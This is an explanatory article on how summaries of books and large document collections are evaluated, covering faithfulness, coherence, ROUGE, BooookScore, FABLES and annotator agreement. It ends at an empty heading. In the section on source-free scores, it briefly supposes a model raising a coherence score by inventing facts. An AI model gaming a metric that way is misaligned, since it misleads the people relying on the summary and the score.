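# Evaluating summaries and syntheses of books and large document collections

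## Why is a summary of a book hard to grade?

Evaluating a summary means judging how well a short text represents a longer source, which may be one book or a large set of documents. A text that combines information from several documents into one account is a synthesis, and it raises much the same problems as a summary of a book. A grader can easily check a summary of a news article by reading both and comparing them. But a novel takes most of a working day to read, and a hundred reports may take much longer, so the people and programs that grade summaries of long sources often work from only part of the source, or none of it.

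Some errors in a book summary are hard to notice without knowing the surrounding text. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They had trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to summarise novels piece by piece. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage, and it wrote "her hand in marriage". The sentence is good English and suits the genre, and the heroine does receive proposals elsewhere in the novel, so a grader who has only the summary has no reason to question it. A grader who looks up only that passage may well make the same mistake as the model.

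### Terms

The marriage proposal is a failure of faithfulness, which is whether the source supports what the summary states. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes. Coherence is whether the summary makes sense as a connected text when read on its own. A summary can do well on one of these qualities and poorly on another. Wu and colleagues reported that their summaries of whole books contained much of the important information but often read like lists of events, so they lacked coherence. A summary of a detective novel can be elegantly written but have poor coverage because it leaves out the murderer.

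To check faithfulness, graders usually split a summary into claims, which are short statements that can each be checked on their own. A grader can check "Mr Darcy refuses to dance with Elizabeth Bennet at the Meryton assembly" against the novel, but not "He refuses", which depends on the rest of the paragraph for its meaning. The grader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades language model output. Some graders also compare the summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person. A reference-free method doesn't use a reference summary, though it may still need the source. A source-free method doesn't use the source.

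### How models summarise a source that is too long for them

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues used had a window of 2,048 tokens. The 67 novels that Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) collected for *One Thousand and One Pairs* average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens, so a novel of average length would fill that window about 62 times.

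Wu and colleagues got around the limit with hierarchical merging. A program cuts the book into chunks, the model summarises each chunk, and then the model summarises batches of those summaries, level by level, until only one is left. They aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold at each step. At tenfold, a novel of 127,000 tokens shrinks to 12,700 tokens, then to 1,270, and then to a paragraph. Because later chunks make little sense alone, the model also receives as many summaries of earlier chunks as fit. The method works for a book of any length, but mistakes in lower-level summaries carry into higher-level ones, and some content is lost at the first step. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that build up love or resentment between characters. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, though together they may be a main theme of the book.

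*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of the coherence of book summaries, compared hierarchical merging with incremental updating. In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and keeps one running summary. After each chunk, it revises the summary to add what matters, and compresses it if it exceeds a set length. At chunk 40, the model therefore has some account of chunks 1 to 39, but only what survived the earlier compressions.

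Many books no longer require either method. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave whole classics to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single prompt. Both models have million-token windows, and the longest book, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, took up close to 600,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for several newer models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5. A single pass prevents errors caused by a missing chapter, but the model may still not use everything in its window. Fu and colleagues found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete although the model had room to write more. Larger collections also still don't fit, since a hundred average novels would fill a million-token window more than twelve times over.

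### Why shared words are a poor guide

A common way to avoid reading the source is to count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE is the usual family of such scores. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose that the reference summary has the sentence:

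> Darcy pays Wickham to marry Lydia after the couple run away to London.

and that a model writes:

> Bingley pays Wickham to marry Lydia after the couple run away to London.

The model credits the wrong man with a turning point of the plot. Yet 12 of the 13 words and 11 of the 12 word pairs match the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are both 92%. If the model had written that Wickham pays Darcy to marry Lydia, ROUGE-1 would be 100%, because only the word order would differ from the reference. A faithful paraphrase, "Lydia elopes, and Darcy secretly bribes Wickham into a wedding," shares only the three names with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is only 26% and its ROUGE-2 is zero.

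Good human summaries also paraphrase. In *BookSum*, Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) compared summaries of the same books and chapters from different study guides and found that they covered the same content in largely different words. They judged ROUGE inadequate for summaries of this kind.

*How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) compared ROUGE with human judgement on long documents. Three annotators graded 204 model-written summaries of scientific papers and 204 of government reports. They scored relevance as the share of the reference summary's main ideas that the model's summary included, and factual consistency as the share of its sentences that were consistent with the source. The paper measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. ROUGE-1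 correlated with relevance at 0.29 for the scientific papers and 0.53 for the government reports. Its correlations with factual consistency were −0.08 and −0.12, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

ROUGE gives a rough indication of coverage in formal prose, where writers tend to repeat the terms of their source. Part of its correlation with human relevance scores may come from the study's design, since the annotators scored relevance against the same reference summaries that ROUGE uses. ROUGE was no help in judging faithfulness. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) had a similar result for syntheses of medical trials. Higher ROUGE-L scores went with slightly better human ratings of factuality, but the relation was not significant (p ≈ 0.18).

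### Why famous books make poor tests

The BookSum dataset of Kryściński and colleagues pairs novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg with summaries from online study guides. In its 405 whole-book pairs, the average book has about 113,000 tokens and the average summary about 1,170. They also hired people to rate summaries written by several models. For single paragraphs, the raters scored fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality. For chapters and whole books, they scored only fluency and coherence, because judging the other two requires understanding the source, and the sources were "prohibitively long". The book-level ratings therefore don't show whether the summaries were accurate.

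BookSum now has another problem, contamination, which means that a test's sources or reference summaries appear in a model's training data. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening words of several BookSum reference summaries, it completed them. A model that can do this may score well on the test without using the book.

Fu and colleagues tested how well models can summarize famous books from memory. For each of 25 classics, two models each wrote five summaries from only the title and author and five from the full text. Model judges compared each summary from memory with each one from the full text and picked the more complete of the two. On average, the summaries from the full text won, but for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory won most or all of the comparisons. The judges did not have the book, so they could have credited a summary for events that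 never happen in it, and a manual check covered only samples from four of the titles. Even so, a full and convincing summary of a famous book is weak evidence that the model worked from the text.

Changing the names in a famous book does not hide it from a model. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels whose main names had been swapped for another test, and the model recognised the originals and identified the changes. Researchers have mostly turned to new books. Chang and colleagues chose 100 from the previous year and found no summaries of them online. But new books only protect a test until models are trained on more recent data. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for that model, so a test built on novels from 2023 or 2024 no longer counts as safe, and someone has to find newer books and people who know them.

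### The cost of reading

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 250 words a minute, a grader would need about six and a half hours to read the average novel in Karpinska and colleagues' collection (98,587 words) before starting to grade, and about 17 hours to read the longest (257,445 words). Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so the average novel would take them about five to eight hours.

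Measuring whether readers agree also requires more than one reader per book. For their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues assigned two people to each of 40 popular new books, which would take roughly 520 hours of reading if the books were of average length. They estimated that collecting training data from people who read whole books would cost more than 50 times as much per data point as their piecewise method.

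OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the company's announcement of the same work, describes how to save those hours by having the grader read the model's own chapter summaries instead of the chapters. This is much quicker, but the grader can't see where those summaries are wrong. Someone grading the summary of a larger section who finds "her hand in marriage" in the summaries it was built from would have to mark the proposal as correct.

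### Measuring a grader

Any cheaper grader must itself be tested, usually by comparing its labels with those of people who know the source. In the invented example below, readers checked 100 claims and found 10 unfaithful, and an automatic grader labelled the same 100.

| | Grader: unfaithful | Grader: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: unfaithful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Readers: faithful | 6 | 84 | 90 |
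| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The grader's labels match the readers' on 90 claims, so its accuracy is 90%. A grader that labels every claim faithful without checking the book also has an accuracy of 90%, so researchers use other measures.

- Precision is the share of the grader's "unfaithful" labels that are right: 6 of 12, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of the unfaithful claims that the grader catches: 6 of 10, or 60%.
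- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 + 0.60) ≈ 0.55.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of unfaithful and of faithful claims that the grader labels correctly: 60% and 93%, which average 77%. The grader that always answers "faithful" gets 50%.

Each label has its own F1. For the "faithful" label, the grader in the table has an F1 of 0.94, and the one that never reads the book has 0.95. Only the second grader's F1 for "unfaithful", which is zero, reveals its failure. Real data can be just as lopsided. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which readers checked summaries of new novels, tested automatic graders on 69 unfaithful and 654 faithful claims, and reported a separate F1 for each label because of this imbalance.

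Agreement between people also needs to be corrected for chance, because two readers who both label most claims faithful will often agree by luck. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. In the table, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49, which is much less impressive than the observed agreement of 90%. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it suits ratings on a scale as well. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

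In Karpinska and colleagues' collection, new readers of six of the novels agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims, for an alpha of 0.96. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, the annotators who marked factual errors had a kappa of only 0.52, so the human labels in its comparison with ROUGE were noisy. When graders give scores and the order matters more than the exact values, researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only ranks.

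### How a grader can come to know a source

The most direct way to check a summary against a book is to have read the book. Karpinska and colleagues kept this affordable by recruiting people who had already read the novels. In whole-source judging, a model receives the entire source along with the summary or claim, which works only if they fit in its context window. In retrieve-then-verify, a program searches the source for passages related to a claim, and the judge decides from those passages alone.

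Searching a book for evidence works less well when the evidence is widely spread. Karpinska and colleagues had annotators examine 121 pairs of true and false claims about eight books. One or two sentences settled 12.4% of the pairs, and a longer continuous passage settled 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. Readers wrote most of these claims to test long-context models, so evidence for the claims in an ordinary summary may be easier to find.

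Researchers can also build the source themselves and plant facts in it, so they know in advance what a summary should contain. Nobody has to spend six hours reading, but the planted material has to fit the text around it. The simplest tests of this kind hide a single sentence in a long text on other matters. Karpinska and colleagues point out that the sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the rest of the text.

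## What can be judged from the summary alone?

A grader who has only the summary can still judge whether it makes sense. For example, a careful reader can notice that a character appears without explanation or that the last paragraph contradicts the first. Grading this way saves the time of reading the book, and it works for a novel that came out last week. It is harder than it sounds, though, because readers often disagree about what is confusing.

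### From ratings to marked passages

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNaC*, first asked three experienced crowdworkers to rate the coherence of 100 model-written book summaries from 1 to 5. The raters agreed little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowdworkers who rated news summaries in a similar study. The ratings also reflected grammar at least as much as coherence. They had a correlation of −0.34 with the number of language errors the rater had found in a summary, and −0.26 with the number of coherence errors.

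Annotators read each summary a few sentences at a time, highlighted every error and chose a type for it. The four coherence types were a new character without an introduction, a reference to something the summary had never mentioned, an abrupt change of scene, and an inconsistency. Three other types covered repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns. In a GPT-3 summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, Miss Manette is about to leave for France to find her father. The next paragraph opens in a courtroom, where a Mr Darnay is accused of treason, but the summary has not explained who he is or what became of Miss Manette.

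Goyal and colleagues collected about 9,600 marks of coherence errors in 160 summaries of books and films. Crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether a short segment contained any error (alpha 0.69). Their agreement on the exact words ranged from 0.69 for unintroduced characters to 0.10 for missing references. Annotators usually marked real errors, but each of them also missed many. In a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, only one annotator marked the statement that Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, although the summary doesn't explain why it would. The researchers therefore pooled the marks of three people for each summary.

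They also trained a language model on these marks. It found unintroduced characters about as well as a single annotator, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.79. The average summary had about 30 coherence errors, but they chose not to turn the marks into a score. In their view, the totals could not be compared because how much each error matters depends on the reader and the use.

### How BooookScore works

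To build their score, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 newly published books, some by hierarchical merging and some by incremental updating. Four annotators highlighted every passage in the summaries that confused them and wrote down the questions they wanted answered, such as "Who is John?" Chang and colleagues derived eight types of error from the resulting 1,193 annotations. The examples below are invented.

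| Type | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Key details about a person, place or thing are missing | "Mrs Reynolds praises Darcy." (Who is she?) |
| Event omission | Key details about an event are missing | "After the scandal, Darcy leaves for London." (What scandal?) |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | "Charlotte accepts Mr Collins." (Why, when her friend has just refused him?) |
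| Discontinuity | The story jumps, or a sentence seems out of place | A ball at Netherfield breaks off and the next sentence is set in Brighton |
| Salience | A trivial detail takes up space | "Mr Hurst prefers a ragout to a plain dish." |
| Duplication | The summary repeats itself | Two paragraphs both explain who will inherit the house |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | Jane is the eldest sister, and later Elizabeth is |
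| Language | Grammar or wording is confusing | "He proposed she and refused." |

A problem counts as an error only if it makes the main story hard to follow or the summary seem incoherent, and nothing elsewhere in the summary resolves it. For example, mentioning Mrs Reynolds in sentence 2 is not an error if sentence 5 explains that she is Darcy's housekeeper.

Chang and colleagues then handed the annotators' job to GPT-4:

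1. A program splits the summary into sentences.
2. For each sentence, the program sends GPT-4 the definitions of the error types, two example summaries with 42 annotated sentences, the whole summary under test and the sentence in question.
3. GPT-4 either writes questions and names the types of error, or answers "no confusion".
4. The program divides the number of sentences with the answer "no confusion" by the number of sentences in the summary.

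For a summary *S* with *n* sentences, the formula is:

> BooookScore(*S*) = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if GPT-4 finds no confusion in sentence *i*, and 0 if it finds any. A 30-sentence summary with 3 flagged sentences scores 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90, which the paper writes as 90. A summariser's score is the average over all its summaries.

Each sentence counts only once, however many questions GPT-4 writes about it, because several questions often concern the same gap. Four questions about one of the three flagged sentences would still leave the score at 0.90. A murder with no stated motive also lowers the score no more than a clumsy transition does, because Chang and colleagues thought any ranking of the error types by severity would be arbitrary. Adding ten clear sentences to the summary would raise the score to 37 ÷ 40 = 0.925 without repairing anything. In practice, though,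 Chang and colleagues found no visible relation between length and score among 100 GPT-4 summaries.

Grading sentence by sentence is also expensive because every call to the model repeats the long examples. In 2023 it cost $3 to $8 per summary. Chang and colleagues tried having GPT-4 grade a whole summary at once, but it produced too many trivial questions and its judgments matched human judgments poorly. Even at the higher price of sentence-by-sentence grading, they estimated the metric saved them $15,000 and 500 hours of human work.

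### How closely GPT-4 matched the annotators

Weeks after the first task, the same four annotators judged the annotations. Each received a mixture of human and GPT-4 annotations for 25 books they had not worked on before, without knowing which were which. They upheld 79.7% of the human annotations and 78.2% of GPT-4's. These figures include partial agreement, where the annotator found the passage confusing but thought the question irrelevant, minor or already answered.

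The average scores were also close. Incremental updating scored 82.1 from human annotations and 82.4 from GPT-4's, while hierarchical merging scored 89.4 and 90.8. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could replace the annotators for that comparison, but weaker evidence for the metric in general, because GPT-4 had written both sets of summaries and averages can match even when the judges flag different sentences. GPT-4 reported omissions more readily than the annotators did, sometimes where another error type would have fitted better, and it reported fewer duplications and language errors. Chang and colleagues therefore did not analyse its error types further.

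The larger gap in the validation is that it did not measure recall. The share of annotations upheld measures only precision, so a judge that flagged only the most glaring problem in each summary would score perfectly. To measure recall, several people would have had to annotate each summary independently, which Chang and colleagues could not afford. SNaC suggests that many errors could have been missed. Goyal and colleagues compared one annotator with the pooled marks of two others and found that the one annotator had caught 71% of the unintroduced characters, 36% of the abrupt scene changes and 17% of the missing references. If Chang and colleagues' annotators were similar, many of the sentences counted as clear would have confused another reader.

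Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that earlier research had ranked models usefully without a complete list of errors. That is a reasonable defence of comparing summarisers, as long as the judge misses errors at a similar rate for each. Even then, a score of 90 doesn't show that nine sentences in ten are free of confusion.

A more recent paper on a related task, *S^2tory* (2026), describes a system that picks out the essential events of a film script before summarising it. Doctoral students trained in narrative theory and a model judge both rated the extracted events on five-point scales. Their average ratings were closest on coherence, at 3.91 from the students and 3.79 from the model. Of the four qualities tested, they differed most on how well the system had removed inessential detail, which the students rated 3.83 and the model 3.41. These are also only averages, but they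 are consistent with the idea that a model's judgments are closer to a person's on coherence than on importance.

### The scores of 2023

Chang and colleagues then scored summaries by five models of the time. These summaries were made from smaller chunks than most of those in the validation, so the GPT-4 figures differ slightly from the ones above.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
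|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | no usable summaries |

All of these models are now obsolete, so the effect of the summarising method is more instructive than their ranking. With small chunks, merging scored 7 to 17 points higher than updating for every model that could do both. Chang and colleagues think this is because updating requires more complex instructions. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2 no longer did worse when updating than when merging. An average novel fills only two chunks of that size, so there were far fewer updates that could make the running summary incoherent.

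Small differences in the table mean little. When Chang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from one set of 100 GPT-4 summaries, the average score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At the larger chunk size, Claude 2's updated summaries scored only 0.6 points higher than its merged ones, though the paper describes them as slightly more coherent. At the smaller size, the gaps between the two methods are much larger than this sampling variation.

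LLaMA 2's merged summaries scored lowest on the metric, and more than a third of their three-word sequences were repeats. When told to update a running summary instead, the model just copied text from the book until it ran out of room.

### What a high score leaves open

Chang and colleagues print summaries of *A History of Burning*, Janika Oza's novel about an Indian family in Uganda and later in Canada. Claude 2's summary wrongly identifies Rajni as Hari's mother. Rajni does have children in the novel, so the mistake looks plausible. As long as the summary is consistent about it, no sentence needs clarifying, and correcting the name would not change the score. The false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* would go undetected for the same reason.

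GPT-4 made a different mistake about the same character, giving Hari's parentage correctly at one point in its summary and incorrectly at another. A judge without the source can tell that there is an error, because the two statements contradict each other. But the judge can't tell which one is false, and the score would rise if someone changed the correct statement to match the wrong one. People are not reliable at spotting contradictions. In SNaC, agreement on the exact words of an inconsistency had an alpha of 0.18 among experts and 0.13 among crowdworkers.

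In another of the printed summaries, the model apparently treated the novelist's acknowledgements as part of the plot. The summary credits several real authors, including Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, with enriching the storyline, and then includes the claim that "mentors and writing programs bolstered Hari's belief in his writing abilities". A reader with only the summary might question the mention of Ngũgĩ, but would probably accept the sentence about Hari.

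The metric can also miss omitted content. Three of its error types have "omission" in their names, but they apply only to things that the summary mentions and fails to explain. A summary can therefore be flagged for covering a subplot in only one sentence, but not for leaving it out. With the larger chunks, Claude 2 left out the entire story of the first generation in *A History of Burning*, yet its average scores in that setting were among the highest in the study.

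This helps to explain why readers' preferences did not match coherence. The four annotators chose the better summary in each of 100 pairs generated by GPT-4, where one summary was made by merging and the other by updating.

| | Merging preferred | Updating preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 59 | 35 | 6 |
| Logic and clarity | 53 | 38 | 9 |
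| Overall | 54 | 44 | 2 |

The merged summaries had scored about seven or eight points higher, and the annotators found them better organised. But they preferred the updated summary overall in 44 cases out of 100, sometimes explicitly choosing detail over coherence. They preferred the merged summary in 54, and chance alone would often produce a split that close. The annotators also compared the summaries with each other and not with the books, so some of the detail they liked may have been wrong.

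There is some evidence that models that write more coherent summaries also write more faithful ones. Kim and colleagues tested three of the model families from the BooookScore study, using the same merging method and chunk size, and had people who knew the books check the claims. These readers rated 78% of GPT-4's claims as faithful, 72% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 69% of Mixtral's, the same order as the models' BooookScores. One would expect this if stronger models are better at most things. But three models on a different set of books is a very small sample, and even a perfect correlation between models would not help anyone find the false claims in a particular summary. Model judges did extremely poorly when Kim and colleagues had them assess single claims without any text from the book.

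Chang and colleagues have a good answer to most of this criticism, since they set out to measure only coherence. They report that every configuration they examined produced faithfulness errors, and they name automatic faithfulness checking as future work. The criticism applies better to anyone who treats a BooookScore as a general measure of quality.

Later researchers have often used the paper's summarising method without its score. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) started from hierarchical merging, the method that did best on coherence, and tried to make it more faithful by supplying passages from the source during the merging. They tested this on 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents, using automatic measures of faithfulness and comparisons with reference summaries rather than BooookScore. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) evaluates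 book summaries through question answering. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) uses "BooookScore" as the name of the merging procedure, so a paper that mentions BooookScore has not necessarily calculated the score.

### When a source-free score is useful

A coherence score is most useful for comparing versions of the same summariser on the same books, such as those with different prompts or chunk sizes, when someone else is checking the facts. It also detects the sort of breakdown seen with LLaMA 2. It requires no readers and no access to the source text, which matters when that text is confidential or under copyright.

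The metric is less suited to separating the best current models, because Claude 2 already scored 91 out of 100 in 2023. If about a fifth of the judge's flags are false alarms, as in the validation, roughly two of the nine missing points were not errors, leaving little room for improvement. A newer judge might be more accurate, but Chang and colleagues validated the metric only with GPT-4, so anyone who replaces the judge has to repeat the comparison with human judgments.

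The judge's questions may be more useful than the score. A question such as "Who is John?" identifies a specific gap in the summary, and an editor with the book can look up the answer. A model asked to revise the summary without the book might raise the score by inventing an answer, for example that John is somebody's husband.

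## How do people who have read the book check a summary?

Someone who has read a novel will probably notice if a model invents a husband for a character to fill a gap in its summary, but researchers have seldom asked people to check long summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on summaries that averaged at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and another 17 had human evaluation only of short summaries, so 73% had no human evaluation of long ones. Of the remaining 44, 37 asked for a single judgment of each whole summary. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well their annotators agreed.

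### Judging a summary clause by clause

Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators agree more when they judge small parts of a summary instead of the whole. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories, which average about 5,200 words, and biomedical articles, which average about 3,100, so annotators could read the sources in full. Three people scored the faithfulness of each summary as a whole. For the comparison, the researchers split each summary into short units, mostly clauses, and three people marked each unit as faithful or not. The score was the percentage of faithful units, so a summary with 17 faithful units out of 20 scored 85. The table shows the standard deviation between annotators' scores on a 100-point scale, with lower numbers meaning better agreement.

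| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging, because an average of many small decisions varies less than one overall impression, and two annotators can reach the same score while rejecting different clauses. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order, but the clause-level scores gave that ranking with less uncertainty. An editor can also use them to find the errors.

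Whole-summary labels may also be too generous. By the usual strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of short summaries that people had labelled as either faithful or unfaithful. Five language models labelled every sentence, and the researchers combined each summary's labels by taking either the lowest, which follows the strict definition, or the average. In two of the collections, the human labels matched the average better for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had accepted, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The summaries in these collections averaged only two to eight sentences, and a summary of a novel has many more sentences in which an error could go unnoticed.

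### Two attempts to save time

Checking every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tried having annotators judge a random half. They compared the resulting scores with scores based on every clause using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and got values between 0.78 and 0.89. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. For the stories, it would still be about half of what it is when annotators rate each summary as a whole.

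Judging a random half of a summary's clauses works reasonably well for scoring the summary, but it is a poor way to find errors. If only one clause is false, the sample will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues warned that this method might work less well on summaries with few errors, though they said the models of the time made plenty of errors. The warning matters more for later models that make fewer errors.

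The other attempt was to highlight the sentences in the source that seemed to match each clause. The researchers took clauses from human-written summaries, altered 50 of them to introduce errors and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators labelled 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences by hand. The median time per clause was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with a program's highlights and 40 with the hand-picked ones. Highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of each summary, before the annotators knew the text.

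When Krishna and colleagues asked five annotators about the highlights, almost all said they had needed to read the whole source. One reason is that annotators can reject a clause only after checking that nothing in the source supports it, and a few highlighted sentences aren't enough for that.

### How Kim and colleagues collected FABLES

For a novel, reading the whole source takes hours, so Kim and colleagues looked for people who had already done it for pleasure. They collected their dataset, FABLES, in five steps:

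1. On Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, they recruited 14 native English speakers who said they had read books from 2023 or 2024. They then bought 26 of the books that these readers listed.
2. Five models each summarised every book by hierarchical merging, for a total of 130 summaries.
3. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. Its instructions were to include the relevant time, place and cause in each claim where possible.
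4. A reader of the book gave each claim one of four labels: *faithful*, *unfaithful*, *partial support* (the book backs up only part of it) or *can't verify*. Readers explained their labels and, where they could, quoted evidence from the book, which they could search on screen.
5. The reader commented on each set of claims as a whole, including anything important that was missing.

For example, one claim about Rebecca Ross's novel *Divine Rivals* was that Roman Kitt's father pressures him to join the family business. The reader rejected it because the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job.

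Letting readers supply the books shaped the sample. Twelve of the 26 have romance among their listed genres, and only one is non-fiction. Kim and colleagues wanted new books to avoid contamination, but they list *Flawless* as published in 2022 and *Sorrow and Bliss* in 2020.

Each reader earned $200 for judging all five summaries of a book, in random order. This took about 11 hours on average, or five and a half minutes per claim, though the time varied widely. Readers' pay totaled $5,200, or $40 per summary and about $1.65 per claim. By comparison, generating all 130 summaries cost $288, and splitting them into claims cost $8.

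Recruiting people who had already read the books saved FABLES only about six hours of paid reading per book, or about $110 at the same hourly rate. This estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and the average book length of about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 91,000 words. Judging five summaries took nearly twice as long as reading the novel would have.

### What the readers found

These are results from 2024, for models that newer ones have since replaced.

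| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus was clearly the most faithful. Its figures cover only 24 of the books. For the other two, it declined to merge the partial summaries because their contents did not fit together. It also worked with the largest chunks, big enough for most of the novels, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead came from the model and how much from seeing more of the book at once. GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4 despite using larger chunks, so larger chunks alone were evidently not enough to improve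 faithfulness.

Some of the smaller differences between models depend on whether partly supported claims count as acceptable. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more faithful claims than Mixtral, but Mixtral leads by 85.9% to 84.6% when partly supported claims are included. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same share of faithful claims, but GPT-4 Turbo had more claims that were plainly wrong.

Even a high percentage of faithful claims leaves errors in most summaries. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, and on average two were not fully faithful. Readers rated every claim as faithful in only four of the 130 summaries. Two of these were by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one by GPT-4 Turbo, one by Mixtral and none by Claude.

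### What one reader per book can show

Usually only one person judged each book, because it is hard to find two freelancers who have read the same new novel. For two books, Kim and colleagues had two readers label the same claims, 115 in all. The labels matched on 91.3% of the claims, but about 77% would have matched by chance, so kappa was only 0.62. The readers disagreed on ten claims, or about 9%, which is roughly the share of Claude 3 Opus's claims that were not judged fully faithful. A different set of readers might therefore have moved the model's 91% faithfulness score by several points.

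Kim and colleagues also checked whether each reader labeled claims consistently. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries a reader judged and found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning. The reader had given both claims the same label in every pair. This is good evidence that the labels were not arbitrary, but a reader who misremembered a scene could make the same mistake twice.

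The two flawless GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries suggest that readers, or books, differed a lot. If 71.5% of the model's claims are faithful and errors are spread evenly, a summary of 23 claims should be entirely faithful about once in 2,200 attempts, but this happened twice in 26. Some novels may be much easier to summarise, or some readers may have been more lenient. With one reader per book, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

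This is a bigger problem for the percentages themselves than for comparing the models, because the same person judged all five summaries of a book, and a lenient reader would tend to raise all five scores.

More readers would help, but they can agree with each other and still miss the same errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers label every sentence in 96 summaries of very short stories. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and by majority vote they found 61 of the summaries faithful. The researchers then checked the summaries themselves, and another group of freelancers judged possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. After the researchers merged the results and removed false alarms, only 36 summaries counted as faithful. The first three readers had missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries, although the average story takes about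 three minutes to read. Someone recalling a whole novel can overlook much more, so the percentages reported as faithful in FABLES are probably too high.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, arguing that people judging from memory can verify only surface details. This seems overstated for FABLES, whose readers had the text in front of them and cited evidence for all but 107 claims. Deng and colleagues avoid relying on memory by asking models questions about passages of about 4,000 tokens, then checking each answer against its passage. That suits their task, but a claim about how a character changes over a whole novel can't be checked against a single passage.

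### What splitting a summary into claims can lose

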